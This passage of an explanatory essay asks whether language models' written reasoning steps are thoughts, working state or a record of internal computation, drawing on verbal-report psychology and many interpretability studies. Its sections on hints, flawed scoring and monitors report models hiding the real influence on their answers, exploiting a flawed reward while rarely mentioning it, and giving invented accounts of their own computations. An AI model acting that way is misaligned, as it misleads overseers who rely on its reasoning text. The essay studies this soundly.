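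To score a step, they change its numbers slightly, add the words "The final result is", and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps as the model wrote them and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step might be unnecessary when the earlier text is sound, yet be enough to bring the model to its answer when the earlier text is damaged. The score is the average size of the two effects:

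score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moves the model's confidence by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's text were decorative, compared with about 35% in Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B's. These figures are the source of Quanta Magazine's report that between 30% and 60% of "thinking steps" in such models have minimal effect on the answer. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. In the small model whose scores the researchers describe in most detail, only 6.4% of steps on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination had a large effect, scoring above 0.3.

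The scores do predict which steps a model can do without. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the steps and gave Nemotron3-Super-120B the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy quickly collapsed when they removed the highest-scoring steps. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on text shortened this way. It still scored 88% on MATH and used an average of 488 tokens instead of 732. This is a cut of a third, although the abstract gives the figure as 66%.

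Zhao and colleagues could also change whether a model used a step. They took the difference between activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations at a step containing an error the model had so far ignored. In a model based on Qwen-2.5, this turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% when they added random numbers of the same overall size. The effect was much weaker in a model based on Llama 3.1. The Qwen model, at least, can use or ignore the same line of text depending on its internal activations, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

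A decorative step is one the answer didn't depend on, but it may still have been part of the thinking, like adding up a bill a second time. Making the model answer on the spot should also favour late steps, because if the last line before the interruption gives the total, the model may only have to copy it. Zhao and colleagues did find higher scores later in the text on average. Plans may score lower because they usually contain few numbers to change.

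In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoided forcing answers by having the model rewrite its reasoning from a given sentence onward. They used the 48-layer DeepSeek model and ten MATH problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect attempt, on average 144 sentences long. At each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times, with the sentence and without it. When the sentence was removed, the model wrote a new one, and they kept only the continuations in which a program that compares sentence meanings rated the new sentence as different from the original. They then measured how much the distribution of final answers differed between the two groups.

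Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier idea mattered most by this measure. Calculations, the most common type at about a third of all sentences, mattered less. When the model was forced to answer, however, calculations mattered most. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but follow almost inevitably from an earlier decision, so the model would produce it again in any continuation.

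In one of their problems, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model started toward an answer of 20. It overlooked that 6 is 110 in binary, and that the leading zero in 0110 doesn't count at the front of a number. As it continued, its chance of reaching the right answer fell from sentence to sentence. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and after some rechecking the model worked out why its first idea had failed. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 would have missed that sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

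The resampling experiment has an advantage that no experiment on inner speech has had, because every continuation starts from the same text and therefore the same activations. When a person silently says "I'd better convert it to decimal" and then succeeds, a supporter of the expression view can always say that an unconscious decision came first and would have led to the same success without the words. In the resampling experiment, the continuations diverge because a routine outside the network picks one likely token over another. If the model does better after writing sentence 13 than after writing something else, the decision can't have been complete inside the network beforehand. The first word or two of the sentence may well have settled the choice, with the rest only spelling out the plan. Even so, the written words sent the computation one way when it could have gone another, which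 is close to Frankfort's claim that when people say a thing, saying it helps determine what the thought is.

Ten problems and one mid-sized model are a narrow basis for general conclusions, though Bogdan and colleagues also report results for other models. They describe the work as preliminary. They chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, where turning points are most likely. A problem that a model always gets right may not have any.

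### Answering without steps

Claude Opus 4.5, a recent large commercial model from Anthropic, solved 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems without writing any steps, and about 91% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Most of the problems came from American middle school and Hungarian high school competitions. When the prompt repeated the question five times, the model could answer without written steps about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school competitor three or four minutes.

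On better-known collections, including MATH, the same model got 80% to 90% right without writing any steps, and its accuracy was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. It had most likely seen the problems and their answers in training. This matters for the decorative steps because Zhao and colleagues used MATH for their main figures, and a model that can already produce the answer will not depend much on the steps it writes. Nobody has shown that the open models they tested can answer MATH problems without steps as well as Claude can, but part of the 30% to 60% could come from the use of old problems rather than from how these models reason. The same measurement on new, difficult problems would be more informative.

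Models like this can answer a fair number of questions without writing, as Varley's patients could calculate without grammar. For those questions, writing is at most one way to reach the answer. About half of the fairly easy problems still went unsolved without writing, and the theorem gives a reason to expect that share to rise on problems with longer chains of steps.

### Dots instead of words

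Taking the text away removes both the words and the extra passes through the model. If only the passes mattered, a model should do as well by writing anything at all. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a row of dots, and their model did no better than with no steps. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained models specifically to use such dots. Quanta Magazine reports that these "meaningless filler tokens" could replace a readable chain of thought, though the task was a narrow algorithmic one.

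More recent large models get some benefit from filler without special training. On the 907 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45% to 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 before it had to answer. Rows of dots and passages of dummy Latin worked about equally well. Written reasoning added about 45 points. Some of that difference could come from length, because 12,000 tokens of reasoning is much more than 300 of filler, but very long filler often made performance worse.

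Consistent with the theorem, dots help because each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the results. Dots therefore let a model do more computation in parallel. They can't lengthen a series of dependent steps, because the dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so a later pass gets no information from reading them. The whole series still has to fit into one pass through the layers. Tracking the ball through thousands of swaps requires tokens that depend on where the ball is. On such problems some content has to be in the text, though not necessarily content a human reader would recognise.

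### Training on the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics*, by Kaya Stechly and colleagues at Arizona State University (2025), gives a stronger reason to doubt that a model's words can be taken at face value. The researchers trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example consisted of a maze, a record of the steps taken by A* (a standard shortest-path algorithm), and the correct path. The steps had a fixed format, so a program could check whether those a model wrote were valid. Models trained on correct records often wrote invalid steps before a correct path. The researchers then trained models on records that had nothing to do with the maze in the example. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct records, and in some cases better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

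*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the same group, describes a follow-up in which the researchers swapped the search records between mazes and varied the proportion of training examples with a swapped record. Accuracy was high when all the records were correct or all were swapped, and fell only when the training data mixed the two. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that a model benefits from having a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the pattern means. Further reinforcement learning made the models trained on swapped records more accurate, but their written steps remained almost entirely invalid.

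These models did nothing except solve mazes in a fixed notation. The group also took language models from the Llama and Qwen families and trained them further on question answering. Models that learned from incorrect steps followed by correct answers did better than models that learned from correct steps. Kambhampati and colleagues cite similar findings by others, including one that a model improved considerably at mathematics after learning from another model's solutions in which most of the calculations were wrong.

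The researchers swapped the steps in the training data, which produced different models, so these results don't show that someone can replace a working model's reasoning with nonsense and lose nothing. A model that has only ever seen another maze's search record before the answer has learned to answer without a useful one. Finding out what a model trained on correct steps does with its steps requires altering them while it is running, as Zhao and colleagues did.

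The mazes are also unusual because the answer is a path, which the model writes out move by move, with its earlier moves in the context window as it chooses the next. So a model with a useless search record can still work through the maze in the text that counts as its answer.

Nobody outside the large companies has been able to test whether their best models behave the same way. According to Quanta Magazine, every researcher it interviewed accepted that negative results about models' abilities, especially results from smaller open models, may not apply to the latest products, whose workings are trade secrets. Evidence from models closest to that level is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found many decorative steps in models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained far more from reasoning than from filler.

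### A state on a whiteboard

Levy and colleagues propose that the tokens are a state, an account they call State over Tokens. In computing, a state is the stored information a process needs to continue. The person in their whiteboard room, whose memory resets every ten seconds, has only the words on the board to continue from. Levy and colleagues stress that a state contains what the next step needs, whereas a log describes what has happened. Several different computations could have led to the same state. For example, a program that computes the Catalan numbers could do two at a time and write only every second one, so that the board would show 1, 5, 42 even though the program had also computed the numbers in between.

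The words also need not mean to the model what they mean to us. In the blog version of Levy and colleagues' paper, a person in a room uses "CHECK" on a board to mark where to resume, but an observer takes it as an instruction to check the previous step. Similarly, "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve a model as a marker for something that no human phrase describes. Levy and colleagues conclude that the same tokens are quite different kinds of thing for the reader and the model, text for one and state for the other.

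The blog adds a complication in a note for advanced readers. To match how a language model works, the person would have to reread the board from the beginning before each interval and try to predict each word as she went, which would rebuild the mental work that had led to it. She would then be much less like an amnesiac reading a stranger's notes, because when she got to "CHECK", she would have just gone through the reasoning that made her write it. Only the words survive the reset, as Levy and colleagues say, but rereading them restores much of the unwritten work.

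Kambhampati and colleagues go further and want researchers to stop calling the tokens thoughts or reasoning. They think these names encourage false trust and mislead researchers, for example into treating the length of the text as a measure of effort. One of the group's models, trained on complicated mazes, wrote extremely long search records even when the start and goal were in open space. Their best-known criticism is of the "aha moment" that DeepSeek's researchers reported in R1, when the model seemed to have a sudden insight partway through a problem. A person's "aha" signals a change in her mind, but they argue that a model has no lasting internal state to change, and that each pass differs from the one before only in having one more token in its input.

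That is true of the mechanism, but a single token can matter a great deal. In Bogdan and colleagues' experiment, sentences in which the model expressed doubt or backtracked were among those that most affected the answer. An "aha" followed by a different approach may be the insight it appears to be, while one followed by more of the same is probably a habit learned from human writing. Zhao and colleagues found both kinds among the sentences in which models claim to check their work. A reader can't tell which kind an "aha" is from the word alone, so Kambhampati and colleagues are right that it is poor evidence of insight.

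Their own proposal is that reasoning text is a learned addition to the prompt. For a given question, some extra text makes a correct answer more likely, and training teaches the model to produce such text for itself, whether or not it makes sense:

P(correct answer | question + added text) > P(correct answer | question)

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the model then does something between matching patterns and reasoning, but closer to matching patterns, and he compared the text to words that people mumble to jog their memory. The comparison is odd coming from someone who objects to treating models like people, since such mumbling is private speech, and psychologists count it among the ways that talking to oneself helps. It would make the text an aid to thinking. The inequality doesn't favour his view over the others, though, because it would also hold if the added text were a sound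 argument and the model followed it.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, takes the opposite view. He told Quanta that "the model is reasoning like a human would" after a proof by one of OpenAI's reasoning models settled the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics, in May 2026. Asked whether the model had relied on outside help, such as a program that verifies proofs, he said that people could look at its chain of thought. He also rejected a 2025 Apple study in which reasoning models failed completely at puzzles that were only moderately hard. He blamed the failures on a training quirk in now-obsolete models and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

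Bubeck may be right about the Apple study, and it is very hard to explain how a model could produce such a difficult proof in a single pass. The proof is therefore good evidence that written steps matter in OpenAI's models. It is weaker evidence that the model reasons like a human, because a model with a private code could have found it too. Quanta points out that OpenAI released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so nobody outside the company can test whether deleting a sentence from the original text would change the proof.

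### What a thought would need besides

Levy and colleagues' account is compatible with the thought reading, because something can be a state and also have meaning. When a schoolchild carries a 6 to the next column, the 6 she writes is the state of her sum, and it means six. The Catalan program that adds 10 to everything also writes numbers that have meaning, because its 11 stands for 1. If a model wrote in a private code, we couldn't read its thoughts, but that wouldn't show that it had none.

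However, something can carry a process forward without being a thought. A bookmark keeps a reader's place, and the reader couldn't easily go on without it, but it isn't a thought about the story. An occurrent thought needs content. For example, the thought that the bins are still by the back door is about the bins. By the rough test drawn from Munroe's abacus example, a thought also has to affect what comes next because of its content.

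This suggests a stricter version of the tampering test for a line of reasoning text. Suppose an experimenter changes 282 to 292 in the multiplication. If the model answers 1702 without rechecking, it has used the figure as the quantity it normally stands for. If it answers 1650, the change has only disrupted its calculation. Zhao and colleagues measure how much an altered number disturbs the original answer, but they don't check whether the new answer follows from the altered number. Checking this would show how many of the influential steps affect the answer through their ordinary meaning. Levy and colleagues suggest that many may, because inventing a code would take a model extra work.

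The binary digits problem is the clearest example so far. After sentence 13, the model carried out the conversion it had announced, got 419,430, and applied a formula to that number to get 19. When it noticed that this conflicted with its earlier answer of 20, it rechecked the arithmetic. The effects of these sentences fit their meaning throughout, and the resampling shows that sentence 13 made a difference. A supporter of the record reading can still say that the network had worked out each of the later results before writing it.

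If any of this is thought, it must be the writing and reading, since a file with 282 in it isn't thinking while nobody runs the model. The model also has to interpret the figure each time it reads it, as with Munroe's carried six, which makes the line more like an abacus bead than a judgement. Munroe holds that moving the beads is part of how the abacus user reaches her belief, though he doesn't call the beads thoughts. The evidence supports saying the same about reasoning text when a problem has too many dependent steps for one pass, or when a sentence determines the direction of the model's reasoning. It doesn't support treating every line as a thought, because a large share of the lines make almost no difference on familiar problems, and the gains from dots and dummy Latin show that the model does some of the work without putting it into words.

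## Is reasoning text a record of thinking done inside the network?

One view is that a model's written steps report work its forward passes have already done. People also report on their own thinking, and psychologists have argued for over a century about when to believe them. They trust some kinds of report much more than others, so the case for this view depends partly on which kind reasoning text resembles.

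### Saying thoughts and explaining them

The most trusted reports come from people who think aloud while they work. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, explained why these should be reliable. On their theory, whatever a person is attending to is in short-term memory, and she can say it aloud directly. Short-term memory holds perhaps four familiar items at once. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head will at some point attend to the 7, the carried 3, the 315 and the 765, so she can report all of these. If she adds 3 and 4, she can report the two numbers and the 7 but nothing in between, because she retrieves the answer from long-term memory in one step.

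Ericsson and Simon sorted verbal reports by how much work a person has to do between attending to something and saying it. At Level 1, she says words already in her mind. At Level 2, she has to find words for something else, such as a mental picture, which may slow her down but shouldn't change what she thinks next. At Level 3, she has to select, infer or explain, as when a driver has to call out every hazard or someone has to give reasons for what she did. Such requests can change the thinking they are meant to reveal, because people attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

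Even good reports of thinking have gaps. Ericsson and Simon compare practicing a skill until it becomes automatic to compiling a computer program. The skill runs much faster, but its intermediate results no longer reach short-term memory, so a beginner may be able to report steps that an expert can't. People also tend to stop talking when a task gets very demanding. The psychologist Karl Duncker concluded in 1945 that a protocol, the transcript of someone thinking aloud, "is relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

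A genuine think-aloud protocol is quite hard to follow. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) describes people warming up by multiplying 24 by 36 and saying things like "carry the 2", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". The paper compares these fragments with Vygotsky's description of inner speech as disconnected and incomplete. When people explain their thinking to someone else, they speak more coherently, correct themselves and adopt more orderly methods. Their performance often changes too, usually for the better.

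Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested this distinction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* by combining 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance on average (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who worked silently. Both kinds of talking slowed people down.

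Ericsson was testing his own theory here, and the average effect can be near zero even if talking helps on some tasks and harms on others. Some later experiments found that talking makes people worse at recognising faces or solving puzzles that depend on sudden insight. But for most of the tasks studied, people seem to think much the same thoughts whether or not they say them.

Doing a task as well while talking as while silent doesn't show that what people say is accurate, since someone humming a tune might also do a simple task as well as someone silent. Better evidence is that people's words match what they do. In one study that Ericsson and Simon describe, people stated the rule they were following and then sorted a card into one of two piles. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they sorted the card according to the rule they had stated.

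### Reasons that people make up

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) drew on experiments to argue that people often don't know what caused their own judgements and choices, and sometimes don't know that anything caused them. A man can give his mother's maiden name at once, but he can't say how he found it. If someone asks why he likes a colleague, he will give reasons fluently, although he may have no better access to the process that produced the liking.

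The blog summary *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes their best-known case, in which passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings that they believed were different. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, but when asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned its position. In another experiment, people who had studied the word pair "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, and they gave mistaken explanations of why they had thought of it.

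Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own behavior with a theory about what usually causes what. A shopper knows that people choose stockings for their quality, so she says she chose hers for that reason. On this account, she will be right whenever the real cause is obvious and plausible, but only because her theory happens to apply. A stranger with the same theory could have given the same answer without being there.

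Ericsson and Simon replied that their own theory gives no reason to trust most of the reports in these studies. Experimenters often asked long after the event, or asked why someone had taken more electric shocks than average, which participants could not answer from memory of a single session. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often report intermediate results. The two sides therefore agree that the woman who says "carry the 3" can report that step.

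An experiment by Norman Maier shows how similar the two positions are. He asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once, and gave them a hint by setting one cord swinging. People who said the solution came to them in a single step didn't mention the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. Ericsson and Simon infer that the hint passed through some people's short-term memory too briefly for them to report it.

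*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that the stocking experiment does not discredit introspection about decisions, and that psychologists and philosophers who think it does have misidentified what introspection is supposed to tell us about. A shopper could, for example, be right that she was thinking about quality while she looked at the last pair, and wrong only about why that thought prevailed. This argument defends her report of her thoughts but not her explanation of her choice. People who read a model's reasoning text usually want the explanation as well.

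### What silence costs a model

Thinking aloud leaves people's performance about the same, whereas writing out steps makes a model much more accurate on many problems. For hard problems, a person's spoken words probably report thinking that would have happened anyway, while a model's written words are probably more than a report, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

A person who solves a problem silently can still talk to herself and take her time, but a model that has to answer without reasoning steps loses the extra forward passes as well as the words. This is more like demanding an instant answer from a person. People would do badly then too, even if their spoken words normally only reported their thoughts. A supporter of the view that reasoning text is a record can therefore argue that the thinking happens in the extra passes and the words describe it.

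The filler experiments weaken this reply, because Claude Opus 4.5 gained far more from writing out its reasoning than from extra tokens without useful content. The words must therefore contribute something that extra passes alone don't. They may still be a record. A shopkeeper's ledger records her sales, and she also uses it to work out her takings. If someone altered an entry, her total would be wrong, but that wouldn't show that the ledger had never been a record of sales. The filler results count against the claim that the text is only a report, at least for problems where writing helps this much.

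People also use words to do more than report their thoughts. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which students who explained a text to themselves understood and remembered more of it than students who didn't, and they mention that many scientists regard writing as the most effective way to develop their ideas. Most reasoning text, with its complete sentences and explicit "therefore", looks much more like an explanation than like "carry the 2". It also improves performance, and in that respect it resembles explaining and writing, which people use to work things out.

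On easy or familiar problems, reasoning text is closer to thinking aloud. Claude Opus 4.5 answered most questions in some well-known collections correctly without writing out any reasoning, so written steps can't have added much to its accuracy there. In such cases the text might be a report of thinking done inside the network, or it might be a habit acquired in training, because a model will write a page of working for a sum it could answer at once. Finding out requires comparing the text with the computation that produced the answer.

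### Hints that the text leaves out

Researchers can test a model roughly as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers, by planting an influence and seeing whether it appears in the explanation. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models chose A more often, but in their reasoning they argued for it on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. These were early models without reasoning training, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the design.

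In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question with and without a hint at a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and others were less so, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude's reasoning text acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and R1's about 39%.

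This design is better than asking a shopper for her reasons, because the same model answered the same question with and without the hint, and the switch in its answer is strong evidence that the hint made the difference. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Some gave elaborate arguments for the hinted answer. This goes beyond the gaps that Duncker allowed for in a protocol, because the reader gets a different reason in place of the real one.

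Chen and colleagues then trained a model further on hard problems, rewarding correct answers. The rate at which it acknowledged hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In a separate experiment, models learned to earn rewards by choosing wrong answers that a flawed scoring system favoured. They did this almost every time, but in most test settings they mentioned it in their reasoning text less than 2% of the time. Training can therefore give a model a strong reason for its answers that rarely appears in its reasoning text.

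But a model can follow the hint in these experiments without working anything out. It reads "the answer is A" and can copy the A in a single pass, much as a person recalls that 3 plus 4 is 7. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes text that rationalises an answer from text in which the model computes it. The researchers repeated earlier experiments of this type but made the hidden influence harder to use, so the model had to reason through it, and that reasoning then appeared in its text. The result suggests that the 25% figure may not carry over to influences that take several steps to act on. It also fits Ericsson and Simon's theory that people can report what they have to hold in mind but not what happens automatically.

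In *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tested how well someone who reads the reasoning text of its own and other models can predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor in this way, though not perfectly so, and longer reasoning text generally made it easier. This property is related to faithfulness but weaker, because a text can help a reader predict behaviour without being faithful in every line, just as a detective can often tell from a witness's muddled story that she was at the house, even if she is wrong about why she went.

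### How one model added 36 and 59

Hint experiments show what a reasoning text leaves out, but not what the network computed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a stand-in for the network with parts that are easier to interpret, mapped which parts influenced which for a given prompt, and checked the map by altering the corresponding activations in the original network.

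When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes at the same time. One estimated the total, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

The model's explanation was false, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning text than readers often assume, because the model gave the answer directly and explained it only afterwards, in reply to a question. Ericsson and Simon would not have trusted a person's report in that position either. Most adults do simple sums largely automatically, and a general "how did you do that?" invites them to answer from what they know about arithmetic. Nisbett and Wilson's account fits the model well, since the schoolbook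 method is by far the most common explanation of addition in its training text, and nothing in its training required it to observe the two routes.

In another example from the same study, the model wrote out its steps before answering. The researchers asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and added that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't easily compute that cosine. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and got 4. The trace showed that the model had found the 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 in place of the cosine, the model also wrote 0.8, but the trace showed that this value came from the 0.64.

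The two lines look equally good, but the model calculated 0.8 in the square root problem and wrote it without doing the calculation in the cosine problem. A reader could catch the second case with a calculator, but only because the cosine has a value to check. There is usually no such value when a model writes that a job applicant's experience is "slightly thin".

### Answers that are ready before the text states them

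When a model writes long reasoning text, it may settle on its answer well before stating it. Researchers look for this with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from a network's activations, such as which of four options the model will eventually choose.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict the final answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from their internal states. As each model wrote, the researchers compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when interrupted, and with the judgement of another language model that could read only the text so far. On MMLU, a collection of mostly factual questions, the probe could identify the final answer long before it was apparent from the text, which continued as if the model were still deciding. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions,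 the model's internal state changed much more as it wrote.

The researchers also stopped the models once the probe predicted the answer with high confidence. This cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The reduction on easy questions measures how much of the text came after the answer was effectively settled.

A probe's early success doesn't always mean that the model has decided. A friend who guesses from a diner's expression that she will order the fish, as she usually does, would often be right even if she hadn't made up her mind. Boppana and colleagues found some evidence that the models' doubts were sometimes real. Changes of direction in the text, such as going back on an earlier step, occurred almost exclusively in texts where the probe's prediction also shifted by a large amount. Those passages seem to reflect something happening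 inside the network, which makes them more trustworthy than the text around them.

These results give the least support to the pure form of the record view, in which the network does all the thinking first and the text then reports it accurately. The view's account of where the thinking happens is most plausible when the answer is ready early, as on the easy questions. But on those questions the text is a poor record, because it describes deliberation when little is going on. On the difficult questions the text follows the model's changing state more closely, but writing it is also part of how that state changes.

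In *Therefore I Am. I Think*, Esakkiraja and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to choose whether to use an outside tool. A probe could often read the choice from the activations before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers shifted the activations in the direction the probe had identified, the choice flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model's text then often justified the new choice.

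Something similar happens to people. In an experiment by the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had turned down. The parallel isn't exact, because the researchers changed the models' actual decision, while Johansson changed only which face people seemed to have chosen. But in both cases, people and models can give a sensible reason for a choice without consulting the process that produced it.

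### When an inference is good enough

A model's account of itself may still be evidence even if it is a guess. Carruthers treats people's reports of their own beliefs as inferences, and he still counts them as evidence. A man who sees that he has been standing at the window for ten minutes may infer that he is anxious about his daughter's drive home. He may well be right, because the anxiety is why he is standing there.

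In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan call a model's report about itself introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They don't require consciousness or direct access to the state.

Comsa and Shanahan examined two reports from Google's Gemini models. In one, the model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, saying that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it has no means of doing. Comsa and Shanahan conclude that this report imitated how human writers talk about their work.

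The other report concerned the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often the routine that picks each token chooses an unlikely one. The network has no direct access to this setting. When asked about its temperature, an older Gemini model often denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. So the researchers asked it to write a sentence about elephants first and use that to judge its temperature. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, noted that this was simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding over flood plains for love, and answered "HIGH". It wasn't always right, but when it was, the setting had shaped the sentence and the sentence had led to the answer. Comsa and Shanahan call this a minimal case of introspection, and suggest that a reasoning model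 could do the same in its hidden text.

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova argues that a model isn't introspecting when it draws conclusions about itself from a sentence it wrote, because another reader could do the same. Suppose a woman rereads a paragraph she wrote about elephants to work out whether she was anxious at the time. If the paragraph is disordered, she may correctly conclude that she was, but she would have concluded the same about a stranger who wrote it. When people know by introspection that they are hungry, it makes no sense for them to wonder whether the hungry person is someone else, whereas a model judging from a sentence could reasonably wonder whether another system wrote it. Zakharova also argues that introspection requires a subject that persists over time, and that a stored conversation isn't enough to make one.

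She suggests testing whether a model can judge the temperature behind its own text better than the temperature behind another model's. If it can't, its report relies only on what anyone can read. There is weak evidence from another experiment that models may have information about themselves beyond that. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict what they would do in imagined situations, and found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model could. Comsa and Shanahan note that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

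Zakharova's objection is strong against the word "introspection", but it matters less for the claim that reasoning text is a record, because a record doesn't have to come from privileged access. A doctor who infers from an X-ray that a patient once broke her wrist, and writes this in the medical notes, has made a good record of the fracture. If Carruthers is right, people often relate to their own beliefs much as the woman does to her paragraph, and we don't conclude that what they say about themselves is useless.

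### What would count as a record

Comsa and Shanahan's two requirements, accuracy and the right cause, can also be used to test whether something is a record. If a weather station's log gives 12 degrees at noon, the entry is a record of the temperature if the air was about 12 degrees and someone wrote the figure because the thermometer showed it. If the observer copied 12 from the morning's forecast, the entry may be true, but it isn't a record of anything that happened at noon. If the thermometer always reads ten degrees too high, the log will show 22, and anyone who knows about the fault can still recover the temperature. Likewise, anyone who knows that the procedure adds 10 to every Catalan number before writing it down can recover the original numbers.

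| Report | Does it match? | Did what it reports help to produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Carry the 3", said aloud during 17 × 45 | Yes | Yes |
| A shopper's "better quality", for identical stockings | No | No |
| 0.8 for the square root of 0.64 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 for the cosine, after the hint of 4 | No, the model hadn't computed it | No, it came from the hint |
| The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 | No | No |
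| "LOW", judged from a plain sentence | Yes | Yes, through the sentence |

Reasoning text contains lines of both kinds, and they look the same to a reader. Levy and colleagues point out that readers are bad at judging from the text which parts of it led to which others. Reading is therefore not enough to carry out the test. Checking for a match requires other evidence of what the network computed, and checking for cause requires an intervention, such as adding a hint or altering activations.

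A line that passes may also record very little. When a model writes 282 for 47 × 6, the line can accurately record the product without showing how the network reached it. Likewise, if the model had written the sum of 36 + 59 as a step in a longer problem, the line would not have shown the two routes behind it. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report the results of fast, automatic processes but not the processes themselves. Hardly anyone cares about the omission when a person adds two digits, but when a model settles in one pass on whom to shortlist for a job, the unreported part may be everything that matters.

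Levy and colleagues doubt that reasoning text could be both a complete record and an efficient aid to the computation. The model would then have to describe its reasoning in the same words it uses to reason. A surgeon can describe an operation to students as she performs it, but if she had to operate by means of that description, she would have to leave some things out. Developers may have to choose how much computing efficiency to give up for a text that people can rely on.

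In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes making a separate record of an AI system's thinking. His goal, which he calls thought logging, is a system that tracks what an AI believes, what it wants and how confident it is, as these change over time. Reasoning text is only one of the methods he considers, alongside probes and other ways of reading activations. The log would use the terms people use about each other, such as "believes that 47 × 6 is 282" or "wants to please the user", rather than list activations.

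An ideal log of the cosine problem would show that the model took 4 to be the answer before it had any value for the cosine, the reverse of the order in the reasoning text. Nobody can yet build such a log for a whole network. A probe detects only what researchers have trained it to look for, and they still have to decide when an activation pattern counts as a belief rather than a leaning. Even so, partial logs would let researchers check reasoning text line by line, much as psychologists check what a person says aloud against her eye movements and mistakes.

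## Is there something closer to inner speech inside the network?

Reasoning text is more like private speech, or notes on paper, than inner speech, because other people can read it and it usually leaves little out. If a model has a closer counterpart to inner speech, it may be in the activations, where the network could use words it never writes.

### Questions that people answer in their heads

Most people decide whether "wood" rhymes with "could" by saying both words silently and listening. In *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, Mann and Gregory (2024) put questions like this to a now outdated OpenAI model from the same family as the one behind the first ChatGPT. The model answered without writing any steps, so any inner speech would have had to take place in its activations.

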